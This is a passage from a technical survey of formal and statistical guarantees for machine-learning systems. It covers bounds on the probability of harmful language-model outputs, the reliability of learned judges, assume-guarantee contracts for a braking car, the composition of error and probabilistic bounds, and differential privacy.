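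With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the method showed that a small Llama model, at one setting, gives a harmful answer with probability at least 1.3 in a million when asked for the best ways to rob a bank. Random sampling with the same limit found no harmful answers and could only show that the probability was below 10 per cent. If people sent this prompt ten million times at that setting, the model would give at least 13 harmful answers on average.

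The bound can also be far too low. When Nazeri and colleagues asked a larger Llama model about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, about 10 per cent of sampled responses named a forbidden software package. Clopper–Pearson gave a lower bound of 2.7 per cent, and the search gave 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. A bound that small is almost worthless, because we already know that a model that can draw any token has a positive probability of harm.

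Suresh and colleagues reimplemented this search and compared it with BEAVER and random sampling on 50 prompts per task. The table shows how many prompts each method classified as risky, safe or open.

| Task and model | BEAVER | Random sampling | Nazeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 / 10 / 21 | 17 / 5 / 28 | 12 / 0 / 38 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 / 11 / 21 | 17 / 9 / 24 | 13 / 0 / 37 |
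| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 8 / 22 / 20 | 2 / 20 / 28 | 6 / 0 / 44 |
| Toxic text, Gemma-3-12B | 47 / 0 / 3 | 8 / 0 / 42 | 20 / 0 / 30 |

A method that gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm cannot classify a prompt as safe. The test also suits BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only if the probability of harm exceeds 10 per cent, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for very rare harm.

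| | Lumos | BEAVER | Nazeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | prompt and response | response | response |
| What is fixed | prompt distribution, sampling settings | prompt, sampling settings | prompt, sampling settings |
| Result | interval with stated confidence | certain lower and upper bounds | certain lower bound on harm |
| Access needed | responses | token probabilities | token probabilities and activations |
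| Who decides what is acceptable | any judge that behaves consistently | a deterministic program or classifier | a word list, classifier or person |

"Certain" here assumes that the model computes the same token probabilities in use as during verification. These probabilities can vary slightly between runs on the same server because of the rounding problems that also affect other networks.

### When a learned judge decides

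All three methods assume that the judge's verdict is correct. A BEAVER proof that at least 90 per cent of responses are acceptable shows only that the judge would accept at least 90 per cent of them. For a prompt about bank robbery, Nazeri and colleagues used a list of forbidden words that included "fire" and "gun". That list would reject a refusal that mentions gun crime and accept a robbery plan that avoids the listed words.

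For toxic text, Suresh and colleagues used the Detoxify classifier and counted scores of at least 0.5 as toxic. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the number of risky prompts for one model only from 251 to 242 out of 318. The result doesn't depend much on the threshold, but it could depend heavily on how well Detoxify recognizes toxic text. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the judge's accuracy and leave the design of better judges to other researchers.

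The judge's mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of harmful responses and 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 per cent of responses are harmful, the judge flags 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9 per cent of all responses. If only 0.1 per cent are harmful, it flags about 2.1 per cent, so a tenfold drop in the share of harmful responses lowers the flagged share by less than one percentage point.

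If the judge's error rates are known, one can solve for the true rate of harm θ:

θ = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from responses that people have also labelled, and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same kind of data in a statistical test that limits the chance of wrongly certifying a model. Both methods need many human labels when harm is rare. With 500 human-labelled harmless responses, the standard error of a 2 per cent false-alarm rate is about 0.6 points, nearly as large as the difference between the two models above.

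The correction also depends on the judge's error rate being about the same on new responses as on the labelled ones. This condition could fail if an attacker looks for text that fools the judge, or if developers train the model to get the judge's approval.

Average error rates are even less useful for BEAVER, whose bounds may depend on a few very probable responses. If the judge wrongly rejected `ls -la` in the toy example, both bounds would fall by 0.30. But a person can sometimes check all the verdicts behind a bound. The trees in the email test had only 32 nodes on average, though those in the code test had more than 5,000.

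### Outputs that a program can check

Some tasks have a mathematical specification, so they don't need a learned judge. In the algebra test, the solver Z3 checked whether the model's expression equalled the reference answer for all values of the variables. This check works only on problems that already have a reference answer, such as those in a benchmark. A proof assistant such as Lean needs only the statement of the theorem to check any proof the model proposes.

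BEAVER and Lumos bound how often a model is right, whereas checking each output with a sound checker guarantees that every accepted output meets the specification. This guarantee holds for anything the model might write and does not depend on a distribution over prompts, so the checker will not accept an invalid proof even if a prompt was designed to mislead the model.

The model's reliability then affects only how many attempts it needs. A model with a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt needs 20 attempts on average, and the chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 0.6 per cent. If the model cannot prove the theorem, the checker rejects every attempt, and the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

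A proof that a program meets a formal specification covers every input, but someone has to write the specification, and "secure" is hard to define completely. Suresh and colleagues checked code with a detector that uses 26 text patterns and 38 syntax queries to find known mistakes. Code that passes matches none of these but may have other flaws.

Even a partial check should cover the final output rather than the model's reasoning. One model's chains of reasoning contained 164 code drafts that passed the detector, but BEAVER classified the final answer as risky in 80 of those cases. In the cases Suresh and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line.

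Nobody has a formal specification of harm in open conversation. Developers can block every response that a learned judge rejects, but this guarantees only that the judge accepted every response users see.

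## Composing worst-case guarantees: contracts and error bounds

A guarantee for the braking car depends on its network, controller and brakes, which often come from different teams. Compositional reasoning derives this guarantee from separate guarantees for the parts. Engineers write a contract for each component, a pair (A, G) where A is an assumption about the component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees when A holds.

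*Pacti*, which presents a tool for computing with contracts, treats A, G and the component M as sets of behaviours. M satisfies the contract if every behaviour of M that lies in A also lies in G:

M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A contains all behaviours outside A. If the assumption fails, the component may do anything. Two components joined together can only behave in ways that both allow, so the joined system is M ∩ M′.

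### The chaining rule

Suppose M₁ satisfies (A₁, G₁), M₂ satisfies (A₂, G₂), and every behaviour in both A₁ and G₁ is also in A₂. Any behaviour of the joined system that lies in A₁ is a behaviour of M₁, so it lies in G₁ and therefore in A₂. It is also a behaviour of M₂, so it lies in G₂. The joined system therefore satisfies (A₁, G₁ ∩ G₂).

In the braking-car example, d is again the true distance and d̂ is the network's estimate. The controller brakes once d̂ is at most 50 metres. Each contract below also assumes a speed of at most 20 m/s.

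| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network | the road and weather are of the agreed kind | d̂ ≤ d + 8 in every frame |
| Controller | d̂ ≤ d + 8 in every frame, and the obstacle first appears more than 42 m away | the brake signal starts while d > 40 and lasts until the car stops |
| Brakes | the brake signal starts while d > 40 and lasts until the car stops | the car stops with more than 5 m left |

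The earlier braking calculations prove the guarantees for the controller and the brakes. The chaining rule then implies that the car satisfies the 5-metre rule whenever the road, weather, speed and initial distance to the obstacle match the assumptions.

### Replacing a part, or finding a missing one

A contract (A, G) refines another contract (A′, G′) if

A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′.

It then works in every environment the old contract covered and guarantees at least as much there. A network that never overestimates by more than 5 metres can replace the one in the table, and the proofs for the controller and brakes remain valid. A network that never overestimates by more than 2 metres is more accurate, but if it needs daylight, it cannot replace one that also works at night.

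*Pacti* gives formulas for three ways of combining contracts C = (A, G) and C′ = (A′, G′).

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: two components joined | (A ∩ A′) ∪ (A ∩ ¬G) ∪ (A′ ∩ ¬G′) | (G ∪ ¬A) ∩ (G′ ∪ ¬A′) |
| Quotient: the part missing from C, given C′ | A ∩ (G′ ∪ ¬A′) | (A′ ∩ G) ∪ ¬A ∪ (A′ ∩ ¬G′) |
| Merging: two contracts for one component | A ∩ A′ | (G ∩ G′) ∪ ¬A ∪ ¬A′ |

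In the assumption for composition, A ∩ A′ contains the behaviours that satisfy both assumptions. The other two terms contain behaviours in which a component breaks its guarantee even though its assumption holds. No correct component behaves that way, so including these behaviours safely weakens the assumption.

These formulas include every internal signal, which makes them long and hard to read, so the tool removes the signals that are invisible from outside. For example, suppose one component feeds its output to another. The first accepts inputs of at most 2, the second accepts inputs of at most 1, and each guarantees an output no larger than its input. The tool returns a contract for the pair that accepts inputs of at most 1, guarantees an output no larger than the input, and omits the signal between them.

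A team leader can use the quotient to work out what a supplier's component must do. Suppose the whole system must turn any input i ≤ 1 into an output of at most 2i + 1, and an existing component turns any i ≤ 2 into a signal of at most 2i. The tool computes that the missing component must accept signals up to 2 and add at most 1 to them.

Removing signals can reduce precision. The tool may return a composition that guarantees less than the parts achieve, or a quotient that requires more than necessary, but both errors are conservative.

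### Contracts with time

The original tool had no temporal operators. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) adds a fragment of linear temporal logic called GR(1). Each assumption or guarantee consists of a condition that holds at the start, a condition that always holds, and conditions that hold infinitely often (□◇p). The conditions can refer to a fixed number of future steps.

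The main example is an emergency braking system. A supervisor chooses a mode and commands a speed, the vehicle follows the command to within 0.5 m/s, and a third component predicts the gap to the obstacle one second ahead. Composing the contracts showed that the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away whenever the supervisor treats the road as clear, a condition that was in none of the individual contracts. With an obstacle at 16 metres, the supervisor could treat the road as clear and command 1.6 m/s, but the vehicle's contract assumes a command of at least 2 m/s in moving mode. Each contract was reasonable on its own, so checking them separately would have missed the conflict.

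They also computed the quotient, a contract for the supervisor given the vehicle. It limits the commanded speed in m/s to the distance in metres minus 1.5, where 1 metre is the required gap and 0.5 covers the vehicle's tracking error. Computing the composition and the quotient took a median of 0.93 seconds over ten runs. The contracts treat the distance as an outside input and do not connect it to the vehicle's movement. The result bounds the predicted gap one second ahead but does not show that the vehicle avoids a collision over a whole approach.

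The method is sound but often stricter than necessary. In random tests against an exact method, Narter and colleagues found no unsound result in 16,000 checks. On non-trivial problems, the computed requirements were exact in 35.3 per cent of cases and the computed guarantees in 78.6 per cent. The method is also slow when it has to remove many internal signals. On one family of Boolean problems, computing requirements took 0.06 seconds with two signals to remove, 27 seconds with six, and more than ten minutes with eight.

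### Why loops can break the argument

The braking table assumes a speed limit, but in a real car the controller sets the speed. Faster driving blurs the image, so suppose the network guarantees overestimates of at most 8 metres if the speed never exceeds 20 m/s. Suppose also that the controller guarantees a speed of at most 20 m/s if the estimates are never more than 8 metres too high. These two guarantees alone don't prove that either bound holds, because each bound depends on assuming the other.

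When each of two contracts assumes what the other guarantees, satisfying both contracts may not make either guarantee hold. For example, a car that drives at 30 m/s with estimates 50 metres too high satisfies both contracts, because both assumptions are false. The composition formula correctly establishes only that the two guarantees either both hold or both fail.

Induction over time repairs the argument if the contracts refer to individual steps:

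1. The car starts at no more than 20 m/s.
2. If the speed has been at most 20 m/s up to and including frame t, the overestimate in frame t is at most 8 metres.
3. If all overestimates up to frame t are at most 8 metres, the speed is at most 20 m/s up to frame t + 1.

The speed limit holds at the start, so the first estimate is good enough. The speed limit therefore holds at the next frame, and the same reasoning applies to each later frame. The delay in step 3 is essential because the argument would be circular if each guarantee at frame t depended on the other at the same frame.

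This repair works for safety properties, because any violation has a first step, which the induction rules out. It fails for liveness properties, because their violations have no such step. Suppose two cars meet at a junction, and each guarantees that it will eventually go if the other eventually goes. Both contracts hold even if both cars wait forever. To ensure that they go, at least one car must guarantee that it will go without waiting for the other.

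If two components drive each other's inputs and both components' assumptions depend on those inputs, the *Pacti* tool returns an error instead of a contract. An engineer with such a loop must supply an inductive argument separately.

### Error bounds that compose

Contracts can also carry numbers. Suppose a chain of components has n stages. Stage k adds an error of at most εₖ and magnifies any error in its input by at most Lₖ. Let fₖ be the ideal stage, f̂ₖ the real one, x the correct input and x̂ the input that actually arrives. Then

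|f̂ₖ(x̂) − fₖ(x)| ≤ |f̂ₖ(x̂) − fₖ(x̂)| + |fₖ(x̂) − fₖ(x)| ≤ εₖ + Lₖ|x̂ − x|.

Applying this stage by stage, with a correct input to the first stage, gives

total error ≤ ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ.

With three stages, ε = 0.1 and L = 2, the error bound is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. No smaller bound follows from these numbers alone, because a chain in which every stage doubles its input error and adds 0.1 reaches 0.7.

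The bound quickly becomes useless as the chain grows, unless L is at most about 1.

| L per stage (ε = 0.1) | 3 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 102 | 104,858 |

Ordinary components can have a large L. If a car estimates its closing speed from two distance estimates taken 0.1 seconds apart, an error of 0.1 metres in each can produce a speed error of 2 m/s, so L is 20. Each time step also counts as a stage, so with L = 1.1 per step and ten steps a second, the bound on an initial error grows by a factor of about 13,800 in ten seconds.

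The derivation also requires εₖ to hold at x̂, the input that the previous stage actually produces. Developers usually measure a network's error on test data, which may be quite different from x̂. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small ReLU network on x² between −1 and 4. Its error was at most 0.27 in that range, but the network is linear beyond its outermost bends, so its error there grows without limit.

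One can instead measure εₖ at the correct inputs, but Lₖ must then bound how much the real network can amplify a change in its input. The simplest such bound multiplies the layers' maximum amplification factors. For twenty layers that each at most double a change, the bound is about a million, even if the network's output hardly changes.

### Small-gain conditions

In a feedback loop, an error can go round many times. Suppose braking tips the camera forward, so the distance error x is at most 0.1 metres plus 2 metres for each m/s² of unnecessary braking. The controller's unnecessary braking b is at most 0.1 m/s² plus 0.4 m/s² for each metre of distance error in the previous frame. After one trip round the loop, the new error is at most

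0.1 + 2 × (0.1 + 0.4x) = 0.3 + 0.8x.

If x is at most 1.5 metres, so is the new error. By induction, an error that starts below 1.5 metres stays below it, and a larger one shrinks towards it. In general, for gains L₁ and L₂, the loop settles within

(ε₁ + L₁ε₂) / (1 − L₁L₂), provided that L₁L₂ < 1.

The proviso is the small-gain condition. If the controller braked by 0.6 m/s² per metre instead, the product would be 1.2 and the calculation would give no lasting bound. The loop might still be stable, since errors can cancel, but this can't be proved from the gains alone. Narter and colleagues cite a 2017 small-gain theorem by Kim, Arcak and Seshia for contracts with adjustable parameters.

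### Local robustness does not chain

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network that estimates distance is robust around 10,000 test images, meaning that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the colour range never moves the estimate by more than half a metre. Suppose also that the estimate for each unaltered test image is correct to within a metre. For these images, with or without such changes, the error is then at most 1.5 metres, and the controller tolerates an overestimate of 8 metres.

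To apply the chaining rule, however, the engineer needs a guarantee that every frame the camera produces lies within 2/255 of a test image that shows nearly the same distance. No camera comes with such a guarantee, since ordinary differences between two photographs change some pixels by far more than 2/255. The proof therefore covers almost none of the frames the controller depends on, and adding another 10,000 test images would make little difference.

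The same problem arises between two learned components. If the engineers add a network that removes rain from the image, the distance network receives the rain remover's output images, which may all lie outside the verified regions. The car could check at run time whether a frame lies in a verified region, but it would reject nearly every frame.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of network verification in general: its guarantees do not cover the whole input space, and nobody knows how to relate them to the safety of the whole system.

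### The weakest assumption a network must meet

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the network in the system model with estimates that can take any value, then compute which sequences of estimates keep the system safe. These sequences define the weakest assumption about the network. The system is safe with a given network if and only if the network satisfies this assumption.

The algorithm marks every state that breaks the safety rule. It then works backwards, marking any state from which the system can reach a marked state without a further estimate from the network. Finally, it forbids every estimate that leads to a marked state.

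They applied this to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its heading from a photograph. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. With distance and heading each divided into three ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and the weakest assumption over the estimates alone had 7. With 101 ranges for distance, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

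If the assumption also refers to the aircraft's true position, it gives requirements for single images. For example, if the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to one side of the line and its heading is more than about 12 degrees further out, the network is allowed to report any of three combinations of distance and heading. Two of these are wrong, but the errors are harmless because all three make the controller turn the aircraft back towards the line. A developer could train the network to meet this looser requirement instead of to report the exact position.

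Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network meets its assumption. Instead, they use the assumption as a run-time monitor that aborts the operation when the network produces a forbidden estimate. The monitor checks only the estimates, because the true position is unknown during taxiing.

The monitor can guarantee safety without observing the aircraft's position because the model contains no wind or wheel slip. The aircraft starts from a known position, the estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine every later position, so the monitor in effect uses dead reckoning. With realistic disturbances, it would have to forbid many more sequences of estimates, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that in some systems no assumption about the estimates alone is enough to guarantee safety.

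The calculated probability that the monitor stops the aircraft also approaches 1 as the operation gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. This calculation uses error rates from 11,108 images. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for an aircraft on a taxiway, but the right fallback for a car on a motorway is less clear.

### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption depends only on the rest of the system, but Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, also use data from the network. A perception contract is a set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a true value and an estimate of it. It is based on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and remains true from step to step when perception is perfect. The contract permits an estimate only if acting on it also preserves the invariant.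 If the network always meets the contract, the system is safe by the same kind of induction used to repair the loop above.

To find a contract, a program fits a decision tree that permits every harmless pair in the data. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree permits but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the program refits the tree to exclude that pair. In a few cases the solver returned only false counterexamples, and Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract without a complete proof.

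They tested the method on a simulated lane-tracking car, using 24,144 images divided into 40 regions by the car's position and heading. The first invariant required the car to move closer to the centre line at every step. Near the line, even a tiny error in the estimate violated it, so they relaxed it there. This shows that an invariant proved for perfect perception may need to be relaxed before any real network can satisfy it.

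With the relaxed invariant and speeds from 2.5 to 3 m/s, the most flexible form of contract succeeded in all 40 regions. Every training image produced a harmless estimate in 30 of them, but some images did not in the other 10, so the network already violates its contract there. The safety theorem therefore applies only if the car never enters those 10 regions, and Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that the car is unsafe with its present network.

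A test of whether the contracts generalized used 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. With the relaxed invariant, the contracts correctly separated harmless from harmful estimates in 99.9 per cent of cases in the 30 good regions and 88.6 per cent in the other 10. For a farm robot that drives between rows of maize, the figures were 100 and 99.5 per cent.

An earlier method, from *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues), describes the permitted errors with simple shapes such as spheres. In a comparison by Astorga and colleagues, it took about 5 seconds per region instead of more than 90, but in the worst region it excluded every harmless estimate. A monitor based on that description would raise constant false alarms. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends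 perception contracts from safety to stability and uses them to find the range of conditions, such as lighting, in which an automated landing system still converges to its target.

All these methods can prove that a system is safe if its network meets the contract, but Astorga and colleagues say that engineers can only test whether the network does. Testing a contract is harder than testing an ordinary property because a run in which the assumption fails satisfies the contract automatically and so provides no evidence about the guarantee. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) lists a sound way to extend testing from properties to contracts as an open question.

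## Composing probabilistic guarantees: what adds up and what does not

Suppose the braking car's network, controller and brakes each meet their contracts in 99 per cent of approaches, rather than in every run as before. At worst, no two parts fail in the same approach, so at least one part fails in 3 per cent of approaches. In the other 97 per cent, all three contracts hold and the 5-metre rule still follows by chaining them.

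This is the union bound. If Eₖ is the event that part k fails, then

Pr[E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₙ] ≤ Pr[E₁] + Pr[E₂] + … + Pr[Eₙ].

It holds no matter how the failures depend on one another, as long as every probability is taken over the same distribution of runs. The table shows the chance that all parts work when each works 99 per cent of the time.

| Number of parts | Union bound | If failures are independent | If all parts fail together |
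|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 97% | 97.0% | 99% |
| 10 | at least 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 100 | no guarantee | 36.6% | 99% |

The union bound gives almost as strong a guarantee as assuming independence when there are three or ten parts, but it guarantees nothing when there are a hundred, because every approach could then contain exactly one failure.

The bound also means that testing components separately takes many more tests. To claim that a car with ten parts fails in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches, engineers have to show a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for each part. The chances of error in the test campaigns add up too. With ten campaigns at 95 per cent confidence, the chance of at least one wrong bound could be as high as 50 per cent, so each campaign needs 99.5 per cent confidence to keep 95 per cent confidence overall. By the earlier formula, each part must then pass ln(0.005) / ln(0.9999)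 ≈ 53,000 tests, while testing the whole car takes 2,995. The lower failure rate multiplies the number of tests by ten, and the higher confidence less than doubles it. Component tests can still be worthwhile if they are cheap, or if the same part goes into many different cars.

### Parts that share inputs

Multiplying success rates assumes that the parts fail independently, but parts that process the same input rarely do. For example, low sun can impair both the distance network and the lane detector during the same approach, and a wet road both lengthens the braking distance and puts reflections in the image.

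For two parts with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one fails is exactly p₁ + p₂ − q, where q is the chance that both fail. If the failures are independent, q = p₁p₂. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) works through an example in which each part fails 5 per cent of the time.

| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
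| At least one part fails | 9.75% | 8.3% |
| Both parts fail | 0.25% | 1.7% |

A chain fails if any part fails, so the correlation makes it more reliable by concentrating the failures in fewer runs. A backup system, such as a camera and a laser scanner that both look for obstacles, fails only when both parts do, so the correlation makes it less reliable. An engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the backup system's risk of failure almost sevenfold.

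Using a different model for each part may not make the parts fail independently. Li had six open language models classify network traffic and then identify the variant of attack. On one dataset, failures in the two steps had a correlation of 0.51, whether the same model did both steps or a different model did each. The correlation vanished when Li shuffled the samples between the steps, so it came from samples that were hard for every model. On the other dataset, there was hardly any correlation. An earlier version of the experiment gave an average correlation of 0.78, but only because the second step's labels were the first step's labels renamed.

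Failures can also be negatively correlated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) considers an agent with two steps that each succeed half the time, where the second succeeds only when the first fails. A confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives a 1/4 chance of completing the task. The actual chance is zero, because the two steps never both succeed.

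With three or more parts, even the correlations between all pairs don't determine how often at least one part fails. Li constructs two cases in which each of three parts fails half the time and each pair fails together in 27 per cent of runs. At least one part fails in 73 per cent of runs in the first case and 96 per cent in the second.

The union bound can be tightened by subtracting the overlaps between pairs of parts along a tree that links all the parts. Subtracting every pair's overlap can make the bound too low. If three parts fail only together, in 1 per cent of runs, the tree has two links and the bound is 3 − 2 = 1 per cent, which is the true failure rate. Subtracting all three overlaps would give 3 − 3 = 0 per cent.

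### When upstream parts change the inputs

The union bound requires all the failure rates to refer to the same runs, and separately tested components usually don't meet this condition. Suppose engineers test the distance network on camera images, 1 per cent of which are blurred. It fails on every blurred image and on no others, so its failure rate is 1 per cent. They then put the rain-removal network before it. This network removes the rain correctly 99 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent of its output images are blurred. Adding the two failure rates suggests that the pair works at least 98 per cent of the time, but the distance network now fails on 10 per cent of the images it receives.

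Let P be the distribution of inputs in the tests and Q the distribution that the upstream part produces. If no input is more than r times as likely under Q as under P, then for the set F of inputs on which the part fails,

Q(F) = Σ Q(x) ≤ r × Σ P(x) = r × P(F), summed over all x in F.

In the example, blurred images are ten times as common as before and sharp ones slightly rarer, so r = 10 and the bound is 10 × 1 per cent = 10 per cent. The bound can't be improved without knowing where the failures lie, because they could all be among the inputs whose probability has grown most under Q, as they are here.

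The total variation distance used earlier for conformal prediction is 9 per cent here, so it gives the same bound of 1 + 9 = 10 per cent. For rare failures, the density ratio gives a much tighter bound. If the network fails on only 1 in 100,000 test images, the density ratio bounds the new failure rate at 1 in 10,000, while total variation gives a bound of just over 9 per cent.

For learned components, r is often infinite. The rain remover may leave faint traces that no camera image contains, and the tests don't cover such inputs. If inputs with a ratio above r have probability at most δ under Q, the bound becomes r × P(F) + δ, but using it requires estimating both r and δ for images with a million pixels.

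Li gives an extreme example of such a mismatch. When traffic classifiers were calibrated on one dataset and applied to the other, their prediction sets omitted the correct label in 100 per cent of cases, for all 12 combinations tested. One model's top answer was still right 78 per cent of the time, but its confidence fell below the calibrated threshold. Nearly all the prediction sets were empty, which an operator would notice.

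Engineers can avoid the mismatch by testing each part on the outputs of the parts before it, but they must repeat the tests whenever anything upstream changes. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which proposes contracts for language-model agents, concedes that if developers replace the model, the contracts keep their structure but all the probabilities need new data. Datta and colleagues recommend conformal intervals only as a check on the final output. They would pass a full probability distribution between stages, which later stages can update.

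A stronger component guarantee would solve the problem. Suppose each part works with probability at least 99 per cent, given that all earlier parts have worked and given what they pass on. By the chain rule of probability, all n parts then work with probability at least 0.99ⁿ, or about 37 per cent for a hundred parts, without assuming independence. But a team that tests one part alone doesn't know what the other parts will pass on, so it can only promise this by covering every possible input.

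### Systems that mix chance and choice

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, developed contracts that cover every possibility in this way. They model each component as a probabilistic automaton. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. A scheduler, also called a strategy or an adversary, chooses the action based on the history so far. In a model of one component, the scheduler represents other components' choices and the order in which the components act.

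An event in a probabilistic automaton has no definite probability until a scheduler is fixed. Suppose a camera drops each frame that the planner requests with probability 1 per cent. The chance that it drops none is 99 per cent if the planner requests one frame, but 37 per cent if it requests a hundred. A 99 per cent guarantee based on one request therefore doesn't hold for a planner that makes a hundred. For this reason, guarantees for probabilistic automata have to hold for every scheduler.

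A contract takes the form ⟨A⟩M⟨G⟩, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues read as follows: whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system satisfies G. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, illustrate the chaining rule with a sender, a channel and a receiver:

1. The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
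2. If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
3. If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

The message therefore arrives in the combined system with probability at least 0.7. We can prove this without building a model of the combined system, which could be enormous because the number of states multiplies with each component. The bound is 0.7 rather than the product of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 because each number is a probability for the whole run. A receiver that misses at most one in eight of the broadcast messages satisfies the third contract, since 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7.

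To check the third contract, a program searches for a single scheduler under which the broadcast has probability at least 0.8 and the message arrives with probability below 0.7. If there is none, the contract holds. This fully automatic search is called multi-objective model checking because it involves two probability bounds at once.

The scheduler of the combined system may use more information than any real component has. Suppose the sender picks one of two frequencies at random, and a second transmitter also picks one. If neither has access to the other's choice, they collide half the time. But the scheduler can use the full history of both to make the second transmitter always pick the sender's frequency. The worst-case probability of a collision is therefore 1, which is far too pessimistic for real radios.

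The same pessimism makes the rule sound, because the rest of the system acts as a scheduler for the sender, and the sender's guarantee already covers every scheduler. Mertens and colleagues formalise this with "strategy projections", which turn a scheduler for the combined system into one for a single component and preserve the probabilities of that component's behaviour.

### Unknown probabilities

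These rules originally needed exact probabilities, which engineers seldom have for a sensor or a network. Mertens and colleagues allow the probabilities to depend on unknown parameters, such as the level of interference, and require a contract to hold for all parameter values in a given range. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the best and worst chance of reaching a state when the probabilities are known, but verification with unknown parameters is as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. There is therefore more to gain from splitting up the system.

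They also give a rule for monotonicity. If raising a parameter never lowers any component's chance of success, it never lowers the whole system's. An engineer who knows only that a link's reliability lies between 0.95 and 0.99 can then check just 0.95. The work is theoretical so far, and the case studies they cite as evidence of practicality use the version with known probabilities.

Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, consider a different kind of uncertainty, in which each action has a set of possible distributions and an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks one every time the action occurs. The earlier rules still work if nature's choices can depend on the past and each set is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, but they don't carry over directly if either condition fails.

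Both conditions matter. Suppose a sensor fails with probability 0.1 when the road is dry and 0.3 when it is wet. A model of the sensor alone leaves out the road, so in that model the failure rate appears to change over time, and a proof that assumes one fixed rate doesn't cover this. The rate might also average 0.2, which a proof that allows only 0.1 and 0.3 doesn't cover.

### Privacy loss adds up

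Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomized analysis can reveal about any one person. The usual threat is an attacker who combines several outputs that are harmless individually. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who sees how many employees receive prenatal care. A single total reveals little about anyone, but if it rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving prenatal care.

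A randomized analysis M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data and for every output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y].

This is a density ratio bound, with r = e^ε. When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. The analyst can achieve this bound for a simple count by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε.

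Suppose an analyst runs k such analyses with separate random noise. The probability of the outputs y₁, …, yₖ is the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratio for the whole collection is

(Pr[M₁(x) = y₁] / Pr[M₁(x′) = y₁]) × … × (Pr[Mₖ(x) = yₖ] / Pr[Mₖ(x′) = yₖ]) ≤ e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ).

The parameters therefore add. The proof uses independence only of the noise, which the analysts generate themselves, so the analyses can all use the same data.

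Later analyses may also depend on earlier results, as when a researcher uses one count to decide what to count next. In the product above, M₂ then takes both x and y₁ as input. Its ratio is still at most e^(ε₂), because the definition requires M₂ to be private for every fixed value of y₁. The parameters also add when two hospitals publish statistics about the same patients without coordinating.

For many analyses the sum is too pessimistic. With Laplace noise, the ratio reaches its maximum only if the noise falls on the same side in all k analyses, which has probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ in Steinke's example. The advanced composition theorem ignores such rare outputs. It uses a weaker definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which requires that for every set S of outputs

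Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

If each of k analyses is εⱼ-differentially private, together they satisfy this for any δ > 0 with

ε = ½ Σ εⱼ² + √(2 ln(1/δ) × Σ εⱼ²).

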